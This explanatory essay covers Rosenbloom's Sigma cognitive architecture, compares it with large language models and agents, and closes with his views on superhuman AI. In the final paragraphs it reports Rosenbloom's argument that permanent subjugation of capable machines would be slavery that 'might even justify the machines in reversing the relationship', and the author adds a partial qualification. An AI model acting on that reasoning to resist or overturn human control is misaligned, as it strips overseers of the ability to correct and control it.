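The same graph acts as a rule when its values can only be 0 (false) or 1 (true). For the rule "if the object is red, it is a ball", the table has a 0 for a red cup and a 1 for every other combination. Cup and ball both start at 1 because either is possible. Seeing red gives 1 × 0 = 0 for cup and 1 × 1 = 1 for ball, so only the ball remains. Seeing blue leaves both at 1, so the rule has no effect. In a Sigma rule, messages travel only from the conditions to the actions.

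Sigma stores all these numbers in a single format, as piecewise-linear functions, which divide a line into regions and have a straight-line graph within each. With enough regions, such a function can approximate any continuous quantity, such as the spread of an object's possible weights, as closely as needed. For whole numbers, Sigma uses regions of length one with a constant value in each, and for symbols it gives those regions names such as "cup" and "ball".

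Learning works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts stored numbers slightly in the direction that reduces error. If most of the balls Sigma encounters are red, for example, the 0.7 in the table rises. Sigma updates the numbers throughout its long-term memory once per cycle, without needing an impasse, so it can memorise facts while doing something else, which early Soar could not do. This shows that Laird's problem did not require separate modules, although he had good reason to think that Soar's mechanisms at the time could not solve it.

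### Abilities built from existing parts

Reinforcement learning was an early success for functional elegance. Sigma has no module for it. Instead, conditionals pass the value of each outcome back to the step before:

value of a place = discount × (reward at the next place + value of the next place)

One of the first tests used a row of squares with a reward of 9 on square 4. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no other rewards, square 3 is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and square 2 is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Gradient descent learns these values over many attempts, and Sigma comes to prefer moves towards square 4.

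A harder test was Frozen Lake, a toy problem in which a character crosses a grid with holes in it and each move can end on any of three neighbouring squares. In *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations*, Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021) found that Sigma's standard reinforcement learning had difficulty reaching the goal. When Sigma also used what it had learned from experience about where the holes were and what each move tended to do, it reached the goal in 79% of tests. The researchers credit the shared graph with making this combination easy. However, Soar can also combine reinforcement learning with other knowledge, so this result does not show that a single mechanism is necessary.

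Episodic memory provides better evidence for functional elegance. In *Deconstructing Episodic Memory and Learning in Sigma*, Rosenbloom (2014) replaced an earlier special-purpose module with the mechanisms that Sigma already used for facts, treating each moment as a concept and the events at that moment as its features. On each cycle, Sigma raises the weight of the current moment and then rescales all the weights. Older moments have been rescaled more often, so their weights fall off exponentially. Retrieving a memory raises its weight again. ACT-R and later versions of Soar use a dedicated mechanism, base-level activation, to favour recent and frequently used memories. Sigma produced a similar effect that nobody had planned.

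Rosenbloom tested this memory on four invented experiences and seven queries. Given the query "silver", which matched both a walking frame and a dog, Sigma retrieved the dog, which it had seen more recently. Given "not alive, four legs", it retrieved the less recent walking frame, which matched both features. But Rosenbloom had to add a generator that creates the necessary conditionals from templates, and adjust some learning settings. Sigma also recomputed the whole memory at every update, so each decision took longer as the memory grew. Soar's special-purpose module stores only the changes between episodes, and takes the same time to retrieve a recent episode however many it has stored.

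Sigma also let Rosenbloom return to emotion, a subject on which he had made no real progress in Soar. Some psychologists explain emotions by appraisals, which are quick assessments of a situation, such as how surprising or desirable it is. Sigma measures surprise by how much its learning changes what it has stored. Ustun and colleagues used this measure, along with measures of desirability and familiarity, to guide a character searching for an item in a virtual room. The character had no knowledge of how to explore. It always found the item, but could take much longer than an algorithm designed for the task. These appraisals cover only a small part of emotion.

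In another simulation, a thief learned the layout of a shop while working out its own position on a 31-by-31 grid. A guard learned how a thief heading for each of two doors would behave, and predicted which door the thief would use by comparing its movements with both patterns. The same learning mechanism produced the map and the predictions. The animation software, rather than Sigma, handled walking and route-finding.

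### Neural networks needed extensions

Neural networks took more work. To run one, Sigma first needed non-linear functions in its conditionals. Rosenbloom, Demski and Ustun tried two training methods in *Toward a Neural-Symbolic Sigma* (2017). Target propagation, which sends desired values backwards through the network, fitted Sigma's two-way graphs fairly well but did not give reasonable results on standard datasets. They also tried backpropagation, the usual method, which sends errors backwards. Sigma's rules for messages did not allow errors to travel back along the same links, so the researchers built a second, backward network, tied its numbers to those of the first, and made an exception to the normal way of combining messages.

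With these changes, Sigma correctly identified 86.7% of handwritten digits after training on 10,000 images, the same as PyBrain, a standard machine-learning library. But each pass through the training images took Sigma 1,029 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for PyBrain. Sigma needed 103 milliseconds per decision, about twice its target. The researchers expected better message formats and graphics processors to close the gap.

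A small neural network made reinforcement learning faster. On the row of squares, Sigma took 12 milliseconds per decision with the network and 62 milliseconds when it kept full probability distributions. The slower time exceeds the 50-millisecond target on a problem with only a handful of squares. Sufficient efficiency was therefore in doubt even on problems that require far less knowledge than a person has.

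### Where Sigma fell short

Rosenbloom calls the lack of chunking "perhaps my biggest failure with Sigma". He tried many times over the years to add it. Some attempts would have produced only rules, while others were meant to produce every kind of knowledge that Sigma can hold. He could not say exactly why they failed, but the central difficulty was how to summarise the work done during an impasse as new conditionals. Chunking in Soar only has to trace rules, whereas the work in Sigma may also include probabilities, neural networks and mixtures of these with rules.

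Gradient descent does not fill the gap, because it changes the numbers in existing structures but does not create new structures. Sigma can learn how strongly red suggests a ball, but someone has to provide the conditional that connects colour with objects. Sigma can also reflect on a problem but cannot turn the solution into a new rule. It has all three nested loops that Rosenbloom took from Soar, but lacks the mechanism that was supposed to turn slow reflection into fast reaction.

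Rosenbloom's group never connected Sigma to a large knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Soar's semantic memory, by contrast, can load existing knowledge graphs such as DBpedia.

Sigma's most promising use was in virtual humans, but even there the group moved to other methods. Under Volkan Ustun, Rosenbloom's deputy, the group began to train characters with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn together from rewards. *Adaptive Synthetic Characters for Military Training* (2021) mentions support from an architecture like Sigma only as something to explore later. Rosenbloom still sees untapped potential in Sigma and hopes its wider range of abilities will prove useful. But he has retired and says any further work will be up to others. One member of the group has explored a new version in Python that might eventually support a form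 of chunking.

### Did functional elegance pay off?

In Sigma, functional elegance helped more with understanding abilities than with building a system that uses them at scale. Building Sigma's episodic memory, for example, showed that a preference for recent memories can come from ordinary learning, which a designer who just added a module might have missed. But the memory slowed as it grew, and Rosenbloom tested it only on small problems.

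Counting mechanisms can also make Sigma look simpler than it is. Much of what Soar has in separate modules appears in Sigma as conditionals, which a modeller or a template has to supply. This moves complexity from the architecture to the variable content without necessarily reducing the total. The objection would be much weaker if Sigma could learn those conditionals itself, so the failure of chunking is more serious than the lack of a single feature.

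The comparison with Soar is not a fair test of the two approaches, though. Over a hundred researchers were working with Soar by the early 1990s, and Laird has kept developing it since. A small group worked on Sigma for little more than a decade. Some of Sigma's slowness may come from its implementation, and nobody has shown that a faster version would fail.

Rosenbloom accepted in 2015 that Sigma might eventually need more learning mechanisms, particularly to acquire new types of memory structure. If so, his disagreement with Laird is largely about when to add a mechanism. Laird added memories once the existing parts had failed to do a necessary job. Rosenbloom preferred to keep looking for a more general part, which he found for memory but not for learning new rules.

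## Large neural networks as a rival route

The AI systems that most people now use are generative neural networks, which are trained to produce text or other output and did not develop from Soar or Sigma. The best-known kind, the large language model, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This training supports translation, programming, conversation and much else, although nobody designed a separate component for any of these tasks.

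### The case for learning at scale

The classic argument for this route is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". With a fixed amount of computation, researchers do best by building in human knowledge. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years researchers have far more of it, so the methods that can use it take the lead. One of Sutton's examples is chess, where a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997 while many researchers were still trying to give programs a human understanding of the game.

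In the essay, Sutton also called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held his 2017 view, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that it was basically the same as Sutton's. The factors that matter most in this view include the amount of computation, the quantity and quality of data, and the length of training, according to a summary of Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that general intelligence had not yet arrived, but he expected the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years.

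Sutton's lesson counts more heavily against some parts of Newell's programme than others. Sutton named search and learning as the methods that scale best, and early Soar relied on both. His warning applies to the rules that modellers write by hand, which Rosenbloom classes as variable content rather than architecture. But Soar and Sigma never learned most of their variable content. Chunking learns from Soar's own problem solving, so it has no obvious way to turn a library of text into broad knowledge. Sigma was about a hundred times slower than a standard program at learning to read digits. Both architectures had general methods, but those methods could not make use of a vast increase in data and computation.

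### How Rosenbloom compares the two

Rosenbloom did not expect neural networks to become this capable. In January 2023, soon after trying ChatGPT, he told the Brain Inspired podcast that its performance was "like magic" to him even though he understood the technology. His best explanation was that text describes almost everything people know, so a model of text contains some of almost everything. He called such models "the next great model of the subconscious", but thought they still lacked the parts a full intelligence needs to correct the subconscious when it goes wrong.

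Rosenbloom's 2025 evaluation systematically compares cognitive and generative theories. He defines a theory broadly, as a body of material about some phenomena, so a language model can count as a theory of the mind. He applies five criteria, first to the architectures alone and then to whole systems.

| Criterion | What it concerns | Architectures alone | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Accuracy, and support for the theory's parts | Hard to judge for either | Possible to judge for both; shared benchmarks suit generative systems better |
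| Lawfulness | Coherence and general principles | Generative ahead | Cognitive ahead |
| Usability | Completeness, clarity and feasible computation | Generative ahead overall, but less complete | Cognitive ahead overall, but less complete |
| Beauty | Clarity, and wide coverage from a small theory | Cognitive covers more; generative is clearer | Generative covers more; cognitive is clearer |
| Comprehensiveness | Coverage of everything a mind can do | Cognitive ahead | Generative ahead |

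The reversals arise because the two approaches are complex in different places. A few equations can describe a language model's design, whereas specifying Soar's takes a long description or a large body of code. But people can read Soar's rules, while a language model's knowledge consists of up to trillions of numbers. Rosenbloom thinks the lack of order in that knowledge probably contributes to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. He also concedes that cognitive systems are orderly partly because people write so much of their content, which reflects how weak the systems are at learning.

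His main result on comprehensiveness is that cognitive architectures contain more of the mechanisms he thinks general intelligence requires, including several kinds of memory, learning and reasoning about one's own reasoning, while generative systems cover far more tasks. Each architecture also has its own gaps, which Rosenbloom thinks is a key reason researchers have had essentially no success devising useful benchmarks for them.

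Part of the paper supports the rival case. Rosenbloom suggests that it may be easier to get broad coverage first and accuracy later, much as a planner can sketch a whole route before filling in the details. He has long seen Soar this way, but he observes that generative systems also fit the description quite well. Centaur, for example, is the broadly trained language model Llama 3 with further training on the results of 160 psychological experiments. Rosenbloom's observation weakens his argument from local optima, because if the danger lies in perfecting one ability at a time, language models avoid it at least as well as Soar did by acquiring many abilities together in one network.

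The finding that cognitive architectures are more comprehensive also depends on what counts as having a capability. Rosenbloom considered it a success that Sigma could do reinforcement learning without a module for it. By the same standard, a neural network without a reasoning module is incomplete only if it cannot learn to reason. Rosenbloom says it is not yet clear how much of what generative systems do is due to their architecture and how much to their vast variable content.

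He suggests that combining the two approaches might provide both the mechanisms and the coverage. Some researchers already put a language model inside a cognitive architecture as a source of knowledge, and others build a broader architecture around a language model. In *Rebalancing Our AI Portfolio*, Forbus (2024) expected language models to become components of cognitive architectures rather than the basis for them. He also wanted systems that learn from about as much experience as a person has and whose knowledge people can inspect.

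*On Minds*, which MIT Press published in August 2026, contains the full set of criteria from which the paper draws its five. In it, Rosenbloom (2026) also reconsiders what architectures, symbols, intelligence and theories are. He maps the technologies used to build minds, including symbolic, neural and hybrid systems, along several dimensions to show what a designer gains and loses with each. This aim is more modest than proving that one approach will win, and it suits a period in which most new systems mix techniques.

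### Reasoning and learning during use

Rosenbloom says that generative architectures notably lack both learning during use and deliberate reasoning. He acknowledges that they gain limited forms of deliberate reasoning from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps, and from training on human feedback. But his sources for these date from 2022 and 2019.

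Later models reason much better. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a similar model. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded an ordinary language model for giving correct final answers in the requested format, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics contest for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer, and it sometimes went back to check an earlier step.

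The network's design stayed the same throughout. Each pass through the network adds a small piece of text, and the next pass takes in everything written so far. The text serves as a working memory, which lets a series of quick reactions produce something like deliberation. This resembles the inner two of Rosenbloom's three control loops, and the model learned through training to use them well. The evidence on deliberate reasoning now favours the rival view.

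Soar and standard language models still differ in how they begin to reflect. In Soar, an impasse automatically starts a subgoal. A standard language model has no such signal and always produces a next word. If it stops to reconsider, it does so because of a learned habit that may fail in unfamiliar situations.

Rosenbloom has a stronger case on learning during use. Companies normally keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it. The model can pick up a new procedure from a conversation, but loses it when the conversation ends unless another program saves it. Soar keeps the chunks it learns in long-term memory. Retraining a network on each day's experience could help it retain what it learns, but new training tends to damage older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

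One response has been to change the architecture. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2024) added a memory network that keeps learning while the model reads. Surprising input changes this memory most, and surprise is measured by the size of the adjustment the input requires. Sigma's measure of surprise is similar. *Titans* supports Rosenbloom's view that some abilities need new fixed structure, but it doesn't show that the whole mind has to be designed together, since the researchers added the memory to an existing kind of network.

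### Agents built around a model

In 2023 Rosenbloom expected neural-network researchers to add more abilities to their systems as they ran into those systems' limits. Many have since built agents, in which a surrounding program lets a language model use tools, store information and act repeatedly towards a goal.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general design for such agents that borrows heavily from Soar. Each agent has a working memory and long-term memories for facts, past episodes and skills. It can act on the outside world, or act internally by reasoning, retrieving a memory or storing one. Its decision cycle resembles Soar's: it proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

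Researchers can test whether the structure helps by removing parts of it while keeping the same language model. Similarity in structure alone doesn't prove that it does. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with 25 characters living in a simulated town. A program recorded what each character observed, retrieved memories that were recent, important or relevant, and prompted the model to draw general conclusions and make plans. The researchers then interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. The complete design ranked first, and the version without memory, reflection or planning ranked last. The added parts clearly helped, although believability is a much easier goal than intelligence.

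The evidence from programming agents is different, because researchers can compare designs as the underlying models improve. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model commands designed for searching and editing code. The model solved 18% of 300 real software problems with these commands, and 11% with only an ordinary command line. In 2025 members of the same group released a version of about 100 lines of code that returned to the ordinary command line and, with a newer model, solved 65% of another selection of problems. The two selections differ, so the exact size of the gain means little, but a better model with a simpler design could now solve most of the problems it was given.

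One would expect this from Sutton's lesson. Designed parts help when a model is weak at something, and training can later make some of them unnecessary. Training alone seems less likely to replace a memory that lasts across tasks, since the model's weights do not change between them. Agents therefore support Rosenbloom's claim that a mind needs more than a trained network, but the necessary additions may be few and simple.

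### Breadth and reliability

Rosenbloom credits generative systems with wide coverage, but a system can attempt a task without doing it reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, the average fell to 86%.

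Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If each of a job's 20 steps succeeds 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole job succeeds only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better, which is one reason reflection is valuable, whether it is built in or learned.

Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception and found that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These results fit Rosenbloom's view that a complete architecture has to unite perception with thought. They don't show that Sigma's way of uniting them would work better, because Rosenbloom's group tested Sigma's perception only on much simpler problems.

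Performance on paid work has improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often people judge their work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Most projects still fell short of the professional standard, but a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that generative systems have reached a local optimum. Nobody has reported a comparable result for Soar or Sigma. The unreliability of generative systems is a reason to look for improvements but not yet to prefer a cognitive architecture.

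### Superhuman intelligence and its ethics

Rosenbloom told Muehlhauser in 2013 that he was unsure whether superhuman *general* intelligence is possible. He accepted that machines could far exceed people at particular tasks. But if human minds are close to the best possible for the general environment people live in, machines may not be able to surpass them by much in general intelligence. He drew this idea from rational analysis, an approach in psychology that explains features of the mind as near-optimal solutions to the problems people face.

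Mathematics has since provided a hard test of special ability. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, as *The Decoder* reported. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

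These proofs do not demonstrate superhuman general intelligence under Rosenbloom's distinction, and models that still make mistakes on questions most people find easy have uneven abilities. But rational analysis gives little reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. At most, it suggests that people do well given their brain size, lifespan and the environment in which they evolved. People did not evolve to prove theorems about the permanent, and a machine can have more memory, run faster and work as many copies at once.

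Rosenbloom also saw that machines could transform society without surpassing the best human minds overall. There might be an endless supply of systems as intelligent as the most intelligent person, or human-level systems closely linked to superhuman specialised tools. He guessed that in either case people would become marginal unless they extended themselves through genetic changes or by merging with computers.

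He objected to any plan to keep such systems permanently subjugated and doubted that anyone could guarantee its success. If machines came to equal or exceed people in intelligence "and other attributes", he said, holding them in what would effectively be "a new form of slavery" would degrade both sides and might even justify the machines in reversing the relationship. He wanted a broader ethics that assigns rights and responsibilities to agents, natural or artificial, according to their characteristics.

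He did not list those other attributes, but they matter a great deal. A capacity to suffer would give a system interests that people could harm, whereas skill at mathematics alone does not. He also objected to *perpetual* subjection, so people could still control a system while they find out whether they can trust it. Rosenbloom said he had no particular expertise on these questions, but he saw no real long-term alternative to taking the ethical high ground, even if machines might eventually supersede humanity or merge with it.
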